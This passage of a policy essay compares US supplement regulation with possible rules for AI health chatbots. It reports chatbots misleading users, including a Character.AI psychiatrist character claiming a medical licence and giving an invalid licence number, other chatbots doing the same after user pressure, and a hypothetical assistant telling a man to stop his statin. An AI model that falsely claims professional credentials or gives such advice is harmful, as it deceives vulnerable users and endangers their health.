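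Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The count will not show how often the safeguard failed or what happened to the people who were referred. The reporting duty also leaves out physical illness, so it would not have covered the bromide case even if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot.

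### Objections to reporting

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a reporting duty could put those conversations in a government file. If they knew that, some might stop asking about suicidal thoughts or an unwanted pregnancy. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.7% of 6,514 Reddit posts about the security, privacy and trustworthiness of health care AI were about personally identifiable information, compared with 31.6% about human oversight and 29.4% about clinical safety. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they are weak evidence that users would consent to reporting, because the posts came from medical forums and many were about hospital software.

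A better approach is to limit what the company shares. The initial report could contain the model version, a summary and the outcome, and the company would send the transcript only if the patient or family agreed. The company would have to preserve the conversation once it heard of a serious injury, but it would not have to keep everyone's conversations indefinitely. Some transcripts would be deleted before anyone reported an injury, which seems acceptable.

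Officials might also receive far more reports than they could read. If one in 100,000 of the people who discuss their health with ChatGPT filed a complaint each week, officials would receive about 120,000 complaints a year, nearly 60 times as many reports as supplement companies had to send the FDA in 2011. The California group warns that overly broad criteria have made useful reports hard to find in other fields, and the European Commission gives a similar reason for requiring reports only of serious incidents.

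Limiting reports to serious harm would deal with most of this, but it would hide early warnings, as it does with supplements. AI companies could report minor complaints as totals by type and model version instead of individually. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* goes further and calls for companies to share anonymised data on uncertain and borderline events with independent researchers and health authorities. Software can sort such data far more cheaply than FDA staff could once read letters about upset stomachs, though the results would need checking.

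The objection that companies would be judging themselves is harder to answer. Metabolife kept its customers' complaints from the FDA. An AI company could do something subtler and treat an injury as the user's mistake. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that, when asked about the bromide case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to terms saying that the company's services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also said that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. OpenAI did not say in either response whether it had looked for other users who had received the same advice.

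Patients and doctors therefore need a way to report directly to the regulator. The regulator could then compare their reports with the company's and ask about any that were missing. Inspectors should also be able to read the company's complaint records, as the FDA can with supplement makers. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* suggests independent safety oversight for the most widely used products, alongside standardised reports and regular audits. These measures would make it riskier for a company not to report problems it found, but they wouldn't force it to search its logs for them.

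The opposite worry is that chatbots will be blamed for illnesses they did not cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), all psychiatrists, describe a patient with new-onset psychosis in connection with chatbot use. They say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing illness. Becoming psychotic may also lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot.

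Retelling can make a case seem more certain than it was. *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the man swap his salt for sodium bromide, but his doctors had only his recollection to go on. They thought the chatbot had probably been discussing something else. A public database of unchecked reports could lead to many such stories.

Adverse event reporting has always accepted this problem, but chatbots have an advantage over supplements because a transcript can be evidence for the company as well as against it. If ChatGPT had told the man never to eat sodium bromide, OpenAI would have had good reason to provide the transcript. Regulators could mark each public report to show whether anyone has checked the transcript.

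### A workable threshold

A reporting rule for AI health guidance could use the legal definition of a serious adverse event for supplements. The company providing the assistant would report any such event it learned of if someone with direct knowledge, such as the patient, a relative or a doctor, believed that an identifiable AI answer had contributed. It would also report if its staff found a conversation in which a user described such an event after following the assistant's advice. As with supplements, the company would not need proof that its product caused the harm, and reporting would not be an admission of fault.

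The company would have 15 days to send the regulator the date, the model version, the relevant part of the exchange if the patient agreed, and a count of similar answers to other users. Patients could report from within the chat. Doctors could use a form with a question about whether the patient had consulted an AI system, because many patients won't think to mention it. The regulator would give the company's report and the doctor's report the same case number, so that staff could match the advice to the outcome.

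The bromide case would meet this threshold once the man explained what he had done. An overdose after a wrong answer about insulin would also meet it if the patient or family knew where the dose came from. A suicide attempt might qualify if relatives found the conversation.

A similar reporting rule for AI health guidance would miss most cases of false reassurance, since few patients will connect a late diagnosis with a chatbot's answer. Even when a patient does, the doctor may not be able to tell whether an earlier appointment would have changed anything. Better reporting forms wouldn't help find many of these cases, so researchers would have to sample users who asked about worrying symptoms and, with their consent, check their medical records months later.

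It would also leave out needless alarm, because an unnecessary scan or a sleepless night is not a serious event, even when a chatbot causes many of them. And if someone runs an open-weight model at home, there may be no company with a log to search. A doctor could still report the injury, but the only record of the conversation would be on the patient's computer, if the patient had saved it.

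## What may supplement sellers claim, and who checks?

Regulators learn of injuries only after they happen, and often never learn of them. Rules on claims can work earlier, by stopping a company from persuading people to take a product for something it can't do. In the United States, a supplement seller may describe what its product does for a healthy body but may not claim that it treats a disease. The seller decides for itself whether it has enough evidence for the claims it makes.

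### One capsule, six labels

Plant sterols are fatty substances that reduce the amount of cholesterol the gut absorbs. Suppose a company sells them in capsules. The table shows how the law treats the same capsule under different labels.

| Wording | Legal category | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already normal" | Structure/function claim | Hold evidence, print a disclaimer and notify the FDA |
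| "Supports healthy cholesterol" | Borderline | The same, and risk an objection from the FDA |
| "May reduce the risk of heart disease" | Health claim | Meet the terms of an FDA regulation that allows the claim |
| "Lowers high cholesterol" | Disease claim | Get the capsule approved as a drug |
| "Helps your statin work better" | Disease claim | Get the capsule approved as a drug |
| "A natural alternative to statins" | Disease claim | Get the capsule approved as a drug |

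In its 2000 rule on these claims, the FDA reasoned that a company may claim to maintain normal cholesterol, but that a claim to lower high cholesterol is a claim to treat disease, because a high level is a sign of disease. The agency knew that many people think of cholesterol only as a cause of heart attacks, and it wanted companies to specify that they meant levels already in the normal range. "Supports healthy cholesterol" doesn't specify this, and a shopper who has tested high could easily read it as a promise to lower their cholesterol.

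The two statin labels don't name a disease, but people know what statins treat. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *The Dos and Don'ts of Dietary Supplement Labeling*, a supplement legally becomes a drug if its seller claims that it can replace a treatment for a disease or boost a particular drug. The same applies if the seller claims that it relieves a drug's side effects and those side effects are themselves a disease.

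When a company prints a disease claim, the FDA usually sends a warning letter first. It can then ask a court to seize the stock or stop sales. Quality Assurance Magazine mentions one batch of letters to ten companies.

Health claims, which link a nutrient to a lower risk of disease, are the exception. The FDA allows one only if qualified experts largely agree that the evidence supports it, a standard called "significant scientific agreement". The Congressional Research Service counts twelve approved claims, including one for plant sterols and heart disease. The European Union requires authorisation for a much wider range of health claims.

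In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled on the difference between reducing the risk of a disease and treating it. The marketers of saw palmetto, a plant extract, wanted to claim that it could improve urine flow in men with a mildly enlarged prostate. They argued that this was a health claim because it linked a nutrient to a disease. The FDA called it a drug claim because the men already had the condition, and the court accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so a company could try the argument again.

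Pictures and brand names also count as claims. A heart symbol may suggest protection from heart disease or merely refer to the heart. The FDA has said that no bright-line test exists, and it decides case by case after looking at the whole label.

Before 1994 the law was stricter about claims that mentioned no disease. Congress had widened the definition of a drug in 1938 to cover slimming products, because obesity did not then count as a disease. Gilhooley explains that sellers could still claim a nutritional effect for a supplement, such as calcium's effect on bones, but a pill marketed as blocking starch absorption was a drug. In 1994, DSHEA let sellers claim drug-like effects on the body without approval, provided they had evidence. Gilhooley considers this arrangement as a possible "third way" between approval and no regulation.

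### The conditions for a structure/function claim

The company must have evidence that its claim is truthful and not misleading. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has not set a standard for the type or quality of evidence required. In non-binding guidance, the agency recommends the test the FTC uses for advertising.

The company must also send the FDA the text of the claim within 30 days after it starts selling a product that carries the claim, so a claim can be in shops for a month before the agency learns of it. The company certifies that it has the evidence but does not have to send it. If the wording looks like a disease claim, the FDA may reply with a "courtesy letter" objecting to it. The agency has sent thousands of these letters, according to a petition by the Council for Responsible Nutrition (2026), the supplement trade group.

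Finally, the label must carry a disclaimer in bold type. In it, the company must explain that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim, and add that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". Those last words help the company argue that its product is not a drug, because the law defines a drug by its intended use. Buyers cannot tell from the disclaimer how much evidence there is for the claim, or that nobody outside the company may have looked at that evidence.

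### Where the disclaimer goes

An FDA regulation requires the disclaimer to appear next to each claim or be linked to it by an asterisk. The disclaimer also "shall appear on each panel" of the label that has such a claim. Most companies ignored this second requirement, putting claims on the front with an asterisk and printing the disclaimer once, on the side or back.

The FDA did not pursue companies that left the disclaimer off some panels of their labels. But a growing number of class-action lawsuits argued that these labels broke the rule, according to the Council for Responsible Nutrition's *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025). Trade groups asked the agency for help. One letter, quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025), argued that the every-panel rule "exceeds the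 demands of the statute".

FDA largely agreed on 11 December 2025. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, wrote that the agency had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement" and would not enforce it while considering repeal. He expected repeal to reduce "label clutter and unnecessary costs". Companies must still print the disclaimer on the label and link every claim to it. The letter does not cover disclaimers on websites, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA notifies industry of enforcement discretion regarding DSHEA disclaimer*.

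A promise not to enforce a rule does not stop private lawsuits based on it. In May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition therefore petitioned the FDA to change the regulation, through a fast procedure that skips the usual public comment. Under the proposed wording, a product label would need a boxed disclaimer on only one panel. Catalogues and pamphlets would still need the disclaimer on each page with a claim, since readers may not turn back to look for it. The Council also asked the FDA to apply the change retroactively and declare that it overrides private lawsuits over the every-panel rule.

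The Council argues that the industry was obeying the rule all along, because a disclaimer "appears" on the front of a bottle if an asterisk there leads the buyer to the text on the back. This reading is strained, since the regulation already requires an asterisk wherever the disclaimer isn't beside the claim, and the sentence about each panel would then add nothing. The Council concedes in a footnote that when the FDA wrote the rule in 1997, it spoke of keeping the claim and disclaimer in the "same field of vision". Diamantas also described the requirement as unenforced rather than misunderstood.

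The Council's better argument is that a single clear disclaimer is enough. It cites a 2024 appeals court ruling about wet wipes, which held that an asterisk by itself warns buyers to expect a qualification. The ruling describes what a reasonable consumer would do, and actual shoppers may behave differently.

Critics fear the change will lead to less visible disclaimers. Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School predicted that companies would next want the disclaimer only on the back, and then in smaller print, according to HealthDay's *FDA may reduce how often supplement warnings appear on labels* (2025). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, also thought companies could make it less noticeable, but he was unsure how that would affect buyers. A health department spokesman denied that the disclaimer would be harder to find. Pharmacy Times' *FDA May Relax Dietary Supplement Warning Label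 Rules* raises the concern that more people will assume the government endorses the claims, including older and pregnant people who also take prescription medicines.

By early December 2026, the FDA had not proposed a rule on the disclaimer. The supplement rule it proposed in November 2026 is about an ingredient called NAC.

### Do buyers notice the disclaimer?

The placement of the disclaimer matters less if people ignore it anyway. In 2015, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of the disclaimer in *Health Affairs*. They found that consumers mostly ignore it and wrongly believe that the government vouches for supplements, according to *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter. People thought a supplement was about equally safe whether or not they saw the disclaimer. The trade magazine MM+M adds that many readers dismissed it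 as something companies print to protect themselves from liability.

They were partly right, which may be why the disclaimer doesn't worry them. A fuller explanation seems to work better, though a label has little room for one. People who were taught how DSHEA works rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did.

A 2012 survey of American soldiers, *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, found that 30.3% thought the government requires all supplements on sale to be safe, while only 3.8% thought it requires them to work. The belief about safety is right in a sense, because selling an unsafe supplement is illegal, but the soldiers may not have known that nobody checks supplements for safety before they are sold.

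Label claims affect what people believe about a supplement. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025), 2,239 American adults each saw one of four labels for the same fish oil. Large trials have found that fish oil supplements don't prevent heart attacks, but 53.9% of people who saw a label with no health claim thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of one. Among people who saw "supports heart health", 62.5% thought so. The difference was larger among people who didn't already take fish oil: 43.3% thought so without the claim and 56.0% with it.

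The researchers then invented a supplement, Viadin H, so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. They showed its label to another 2,164 people. About 40% of those who read "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function" thought it would help prevent a heart attack, compared with about 20% to 23% of those who read a claim about the brain. The brain claims also roughly doubled the share who thought the supplement would improve memory in people with dementia.

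Some people were probably clicking at random, since a few in every group thought Viadin H would prevent cancer. But random clicking can't explain the differences between the groups, because people were randomly assigned to labels. The study varied the claims but not the disclaimer, and did not measure whether anyone would buy the product. Still, it found that many people read a structure/function claim as a disease claim, which challenges the distinction on which the law depends. Assadourian and colleagues want the FDA to review the wording of structure/function claims as it reviews health claims.

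### The free-speech limit

The FDA might respond to such evidence by banning vague claims, but the First Amendment limits its power to do so. Labels are commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. The government can ban misleading commercial speech outright. To restrict commercial speech that isn't misleading, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

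The leading case on supplements is *Pearson v. Shalala*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1999. Supplement marketers had asked the FDA to allow four health claims. Three were that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of some cancers, that fibre may reduce the risk of colorectal cancer, and that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The fourth was that 0.8 milligrams of folic acid in a supplement prevents certain birth defects better than a smaller amount in food. The FDA refused all four for lack of significant scientific agreement.

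The judges thought the claims could mislead people, who can't easily check them and might assume the government had approved them. But they saw this as a reason to add a disclaimer, not to ban the claims. They still let the FDA ban a claim when the evidence against it outweighs the evidence for it.

The FDA responded by tolerating "qualified" health claims that come with a statement about the evidence. A company can say that green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer, provided it adds that the FDA has concluded there is "very little scientific evidence" for this. A claim about yogurt and type 2 diabetes must include the phrase "limited information". No statute provides for these claims. Instead, the agency sends the company a letter promising not to enforce the normal standard.

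*Pearson* protects people when an agency is too slow to allow a true claim, as the FDA was with folic acid in the early 1990s. Its weakness is the assumption that disclaimers work. GAO reported in 2011 that consumers have trouble telling levels of evidence apart, and Holistic Primary Care's *Decoding DSHEA* describes FDA research in which the wording confused buyers. One of the fish oil labels in Assadourian's study had a qualified claim about heart disease on the front and the statement about inconclusive evidence in smaller type on the back. Of the people who saw it, 60.3% expected protection from heart attacks, a higher share than among those who saw a label with no claim.

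According to the Congressional Research Service, no company has challenged the rules for structure/function claims in federal court on First Amendment grounds. Companies have little reason to, since they can make such claims without asking permission.

### The FTC and the pomegranate case

The FTC judges advertising by what it leads people to believe, so it doesn't have to decide whether "supports" means "treats". Its old guide for supplement sellers summarized the law as requiring all advertising to be "truthful, not misleading, and substantiated". An advertisement that deceives people about a disease breaks the law even if it carries a disclaimer.

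A company needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for a health claim before it advertises. The FTC defines this as research that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the field accepts as accurate. In December 2022 it replaced the old guide with its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which also covers foods, non-prescription drugs, medical devices and health apps. Under the new guidance, claims of a health benefit generally need support from randomised controlled trials in people. Studies of animals or cells are not enough on their own, and neither are customers' stories.

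In the most closely fought case, the FTC brought a complaint in 2010 against POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice, and pills and liquid made from pomegranate extract. The company had spent more than $35 million on research, and it advertised the results as evidence that its products worked against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In 2013 the commissioners ruled that 36 of its advertisements and promotional items were false or misleading.

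The dispute was largely about how POM chose its evidence. In one small study, arterial plaque shrank by up to 30% in ten patients who drank the juice. A later trial of 289 people, which POM also funded, found no significant difference between juice and placebo after 18 months, but the company kept citing the small study. To support its claims about prostate cancer, it relied on a study of 46 men that had no placebo group. POM replied that fruit juice is safe, and that requiring drug-style trials for food would keep useful findings from the public.

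In January 2015, the appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of deception and held that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements. The FTC had also ordered POM not to make any disease claim without two randomised trials. The judges allowed the FTC to require one trial, but not two in every case, because a single large, well-run trial might support a claim that people would benefit from hearing. The Supreme Court declined to hear POM's appeal in 2016, six years after the complaint.

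POM had claimed effects on disease, and companies that make milder claims can more easily dispute how much evidence they need. Later in 2015, a federal judge in New Jersey ruled for Bayer over advertisements saying that its probiotic helped with constipation, diarrhoea, gas and bloating. The government had said Bayer needed a trial much like those for drugs. The judge found that the phrase "competent and reliable scientific evidence" had not made that requirement clear to Bayer. The 2022 guidance is clearer about trials, but it is not binding law.

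Losing a case also costs a company less than it used to. For decades the FTC had asked federal courts to make deceptive sellers repay their customers. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision the FTC had relied on allows courts only to order a company to stop. The FTC can still recover customers' money, but in an ordinary false-advertising case it must first win before its own commissioners and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

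The FTC can seek fines mainly from companies that break an earlier order or a specific FTC rule. To be able to fine more companies, it sent notices to about 670 of them in April 2023, warning that unsupported claims are unlawful. A company that received a notice can't easily claim it didn't know this, and could face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. Other first offenders may be able to stop advertising and keep what they earned.

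The FTC continues to bring cases. In the first half of 2026 it sued Amare Global, which sells through individual distributors. The FTC alleges that Amare falsely said its supplements, including some for children, could treat or cure depression, anxiety and ADHD, as Sherman reports.

### How well do sellers comply?

The best evidence on compliance is the inspector general's 2012 review of 127 weight-loss and immune-support supplements, which were not a random sample. Only 7% lacked the disclaimer, but 20% had a prohibited disease claim on the label. The evidence companies provided when asked to support their claims generally fell short of what the FDA's guidance recommends. The FDA could not readily tell which companies had sent in the required notices.

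A review article, *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice*, describes a separate analysis of weight-loss supplements in which 53.6% displayed the disclaimer. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because the products without the disclaimer made more claims about nutrient content, which don't require one. Products with the disclaimer made more claims overall, an average of 7.4 against 5.5, so companies evidently don't treat it as a reason to claim less.

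Companies comply best with the rule that is cheapest to follow and easiest to check. Printing a disclaimer costs almost nothing, while a good trial can cost millions. Anyone can see whether a bottle carries the disclaimer, but not whether the company ran a good trial. The inspectors learned how weak the evidence was only because they asked to see it, and neither the FDA nor the FTC asks to see it before a product goes on sale.

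## Do claims rules work when the product itself gives the advice?

A supplement company writes every word on its bottle. An AI company writes the advertisements for its assistant, but the assistant generates its own answers, and usually nobody at the company reads them before the user does. Regulators therefore have to consider both the company's claims about the assistant and the assistant's answers to users. American regulators have considerable power over the company's claims, but only a few laws apply to the assistant's answers.

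### A modest claim and a bold answer

Suppose a company advertises its assistant as a way to "understand your health better". A 58-year-old man tells the assistant that his LDL cholesterol is high and his statin makes his legs ache, and asks whether anything else would work. The assistant replies that two grams of plant sterols a day would lower his LDL by about 10%. It suggests he stop the statin for three months and try sterols instead.

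The assistant's advertisement is as mild as "supports healthy cholesterol". But a company that printed the assistant's reply on a bottle of sterols would be making two disease claims, one about lowering high cholesterol and one about replacing a statin. Those claims would make its capsules an unapproved drug. Giving the same reply probably doesn't make the assistant a medical device, because its maker never offered it for treating anyone.

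Banning disease claims in the assistant's answers would be a poor solution. The ban makes sense for a label because the seller writes it to sell the capsules and every shopper reads it, whatever their health. An assistant under the same ban could not tell the man that sterols lower cholesterol, which is true and useful. The dangerous part of the reply is the advice to stop the statin, because statins typically lower LDL several times as much as sterols do. The assistant also didn't ask whether he had already had a heart attack. A rule for assistants would have to separate good advice from bad, and the distinction between claims about bodily functions and claims about diseases doesn't do that.

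### What companies promise

The FTC's rule that a company needs evidence before it advertises a benefit applies to software as well as supplements. In September 2024 the agency brought a case against DoNotPay, which sold legal help online and called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in early 2025. Later that year the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited a test in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

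Both companies had made a specific promise that the FTC could check. The agency has been less consistent about what AI products write. In 2024 it also accused Rytr, a writing assistant, of producing detailed customer reviews unrelated to anything the user had typed, and its order barred the company from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside, calling it unjustified and a burden on innovation. The reversal suggests that the current FTC is more willing to police a company's advertising than its model's output.

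In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. This kind of inquiry lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can lead to a public report or to later cases, but it doesn't penalise a company or change its product.

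Companies' usage policies are often more cautious than their promotion. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policies have barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but OpenAI said its behaviour had not changed. The company had promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model yet for health questions and as an active partner that would flag concerns, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health.

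A company can reconcile these positions by saying that it offers information to help people talk to their doctors. But the man with the statin would not guess from the promotion that asking for advice about his own case might break a rule. The policy also makes users responsible for staying within the limits, although the company controls how the assistant responds. The FTC judges an advertisement by the impression it leaves, so a restriction in the terms of service would be a weak defence if the advertising led people to expect personal medical advice.

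### Laws against posing as a doctor

Some states now regulate what AI assistants say. Becker (2026), in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, describes laws that stop AI systems from using health professionals' titles, limit mental health chatbots or require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. California's law on titles, in effect since January 2026, covers a product's functions as well as its advertising, so a company can break it through what its chatbot says. Illinois went further in August 2025 by barring AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Utah has been more permissive and authorised a pilot in which AI renews routine prescriptions by itself. Becker notes that the state's medical licensing board has reportedly recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

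A chatbot that falsely claims to be a doctor may persuade people who would otherwise have been more careful. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated author. People found the advice less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI was involved.

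But a law about titles doesn't address bad advice from a chatbot that is identified as a chatbot. Such a law would allow the suggestion to stop the statin.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose site, Character.AI, lets people create characters and chat with them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Her description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

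The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to hold licences in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

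Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. A court can order an offender to stop without proof that anyone was hurt, which helps considerably because harm from chatbots is so hard to trace. The Shapiro Administration is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget expects other states to try using their own licensing laws, many of them decades old, if Pennsylvania wins.

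*Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the company declined to comment on the suit. The company said it tells users that its characters aren't real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) quotes the company as saying that these disclaimers are prominent and appear in every chat, but thinks the defence may be hard to sustain because the character was so specific about its credentials.

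The defence has some merit, because people use the site for role-play and many who chat with an invented psychiatrist know it is fictional. But the investigator asked directly about a real licence, and the character's answer contradicted the disclaimer. Someone with depression could easily believe the character's answer because it was more specific.

The company may also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, as the lawyer quoted by TechTarget predicted. That law protects websites from liability for what their users post. Users create many of the site's characters, so the company might say that a user made Emilie a psychiatrist. That argument doesn't easily cover the licence number, which the company's own model appears to have made up during the chat.

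The company could also claim free speech. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued it in 2024 after her son killed himself. In 2025 the judge declined to hold that the site's output was protected speech. The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that without such protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce an appeal ruling. FIRE's worry is reasonable where a state wants to control health information, but much less persuasive for false claims to hold a medical licence, which states already punish people for making.

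The court does not appear to have ruled on Pennsylvania's request by early December 2026, and the company's bankruptcy has complicated the case. Character Technologies filed for protection on 12 October. Two days later a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists these, including the removal of characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed.

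On 2 December the company announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the platform and its models with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the site running and is committed to its existing safety standards. The announcement doesn't mention doctor characters. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its health and safety laws, but Pennsylvania sued only Character Technologies, so it may have to pursue the new owner separately.

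Conversations with a supposed doctor can also be put up for sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats on offer included some in which users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A real psychiatrist would have had to keep those conversations confidential. The company replied that it was selling a working platform with users' histories attached, not selling data to a data buyer, and that no accounts belonging to under-18s would be transferred.

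### How far licensing law could reach

Other sites had the same problem as Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten companion and role-playing chatbots. Those on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. The Replika chatbot first declined to give medical advice and recommended a health care provider, but it supplied a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

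Laws on posing as a professional deal mainly with role-play sites, while most people take their health questions to general assistants. Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern the advice itself. One alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In the other, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Unusually for a case of delayed care, the patient connected the delay to a chatbot.

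If courts decided that personal advice alone amounts to practising medicine, licensing law would cover the statin conversation. It would also cover many harmless and helpful ones, and companies might respond by refusing all health questions. Becker points out that a chatbot practising medicine under state law might also count as a device that needs FDA clearance.

### Do disclaimers in the answers help?

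A company can also have its assistant warn users during the conversation. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same medical questions to successive language models. The share of answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% among models from 2022 to just under 1% among those from 2025. Companies have since replaced those models, and the newest ones may behave differently.

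The loss of disclaimers matters only if people heeded them, and there is little direct evidence on whether they did. The experiment by Reis and colleagues suggests that people are somewhat more cautious when they know advice comes from AI, but ChatGPT users already know this. Shoppers mostly ignore the disclaimer on supplements, and users would probably also ignore one that appeared under every AI answer.

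A warning about the particular case could do more than a standard disclaimer. If the assistant had told the man that stopping a statin can be dangerous after a heart attack, and asked whether he had had one, he would have learned something he could act on. A law that simply required a disclaimer would lead companies to use a standard sentence instead, because it is easy to write and easy for an inspector to check.

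### Supplement, drug, yoga instructor or family doctor?

Different health products and services carry different duties. In *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) asked which of these duties suit AI tools, including ChatGPT, that people use for mental well-being without a clinician. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and mental health care, and read more than 100 policy documents. The experts suggested the comparisons to supplements and over-the-counter drugs. The researchers added yoga instructors and primary care to cover services, where the way someone delivers the help affects whether it works.

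| The tool is like | What it offers | What the developer mainly answers for |
|---|---|---|
| A supplement | General improvement for healthy people, with little or no guarantee | Honest information; not displacing medical care, friendships or other self-care |
| A yoga instructor | The same, through guidance that can be good or bad | The same |
| An over-the-counter drug | Relief of specific symptoms | Safety, effectiveness and fair access, as well as honest information |
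| A primary care provider | Treatment of specific conditions | Safety, effectiveness and fair access, plus a referral when the treatment fails |

When comparing chatbots to supplements, the experts worried less about whether a chatbot works than about who uses it. One said that an ineffective therapy chatbot becomes a concern only when the person "really should talk to a psychiatrist". The developer would have to detect such people and direct them elsewhere, even though it may earn money by keeping them. If chatbots were compared to primary care instead, the developer would have to make sure these people reached the psychiatrist. Several clinicians considered a proper assessment of suicide risk and a guaranteed referral non-negotiable for any of these tools.

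The experts also wanted each tool to have an "active ingredient", meaning a proven way of helping, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. None of them gave a tool without an active ingredient as an example of responsible design. Cooper and colleagues say ordinary ChatGPT lacks one when people use it to relax.

Most of the experts from medicine, health policy and health technology thought that benefits for many people can justify grave harm to a few. They compared such a chatbot to a valuable drug with a rare, dangerous side effect. A psychiatric nurse practitioner mentioned lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts in ethics and design were reluctant to accept this reasoning when the side effect might be a teenager's suicide. The nurse practitioner also discusses the risk with each patient first, a safeguard that chatbots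 lack.

They were also divided over whether a supplement-like tool is good enough. Some saw nothing wrong with an ineffective product that does no harm. Others thought that a tool of so little use was not a responsible design, or that problems were inevitable if developers judged it mainly by user feedback. Most would hold adults responsible for their own choices once they had honest information, but one doubted that labels change behaviour, since people eat potato chips despite the nutrition label. Cooper and colleagues share this doubt and say that supplement-style warnings on ChatGPT would not solve the problem alone.

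The FDA does not require supplements to contain proven active ingredients. A supplement maker must hold evidence for the claims it makes, but it can sell a capsule that does nothing. The experts assume otherwise when they urge developers to do at least what the FDA requires of supplements. A chatbot held to the supplement standard would therefore owe its users even less than the experts supposed.

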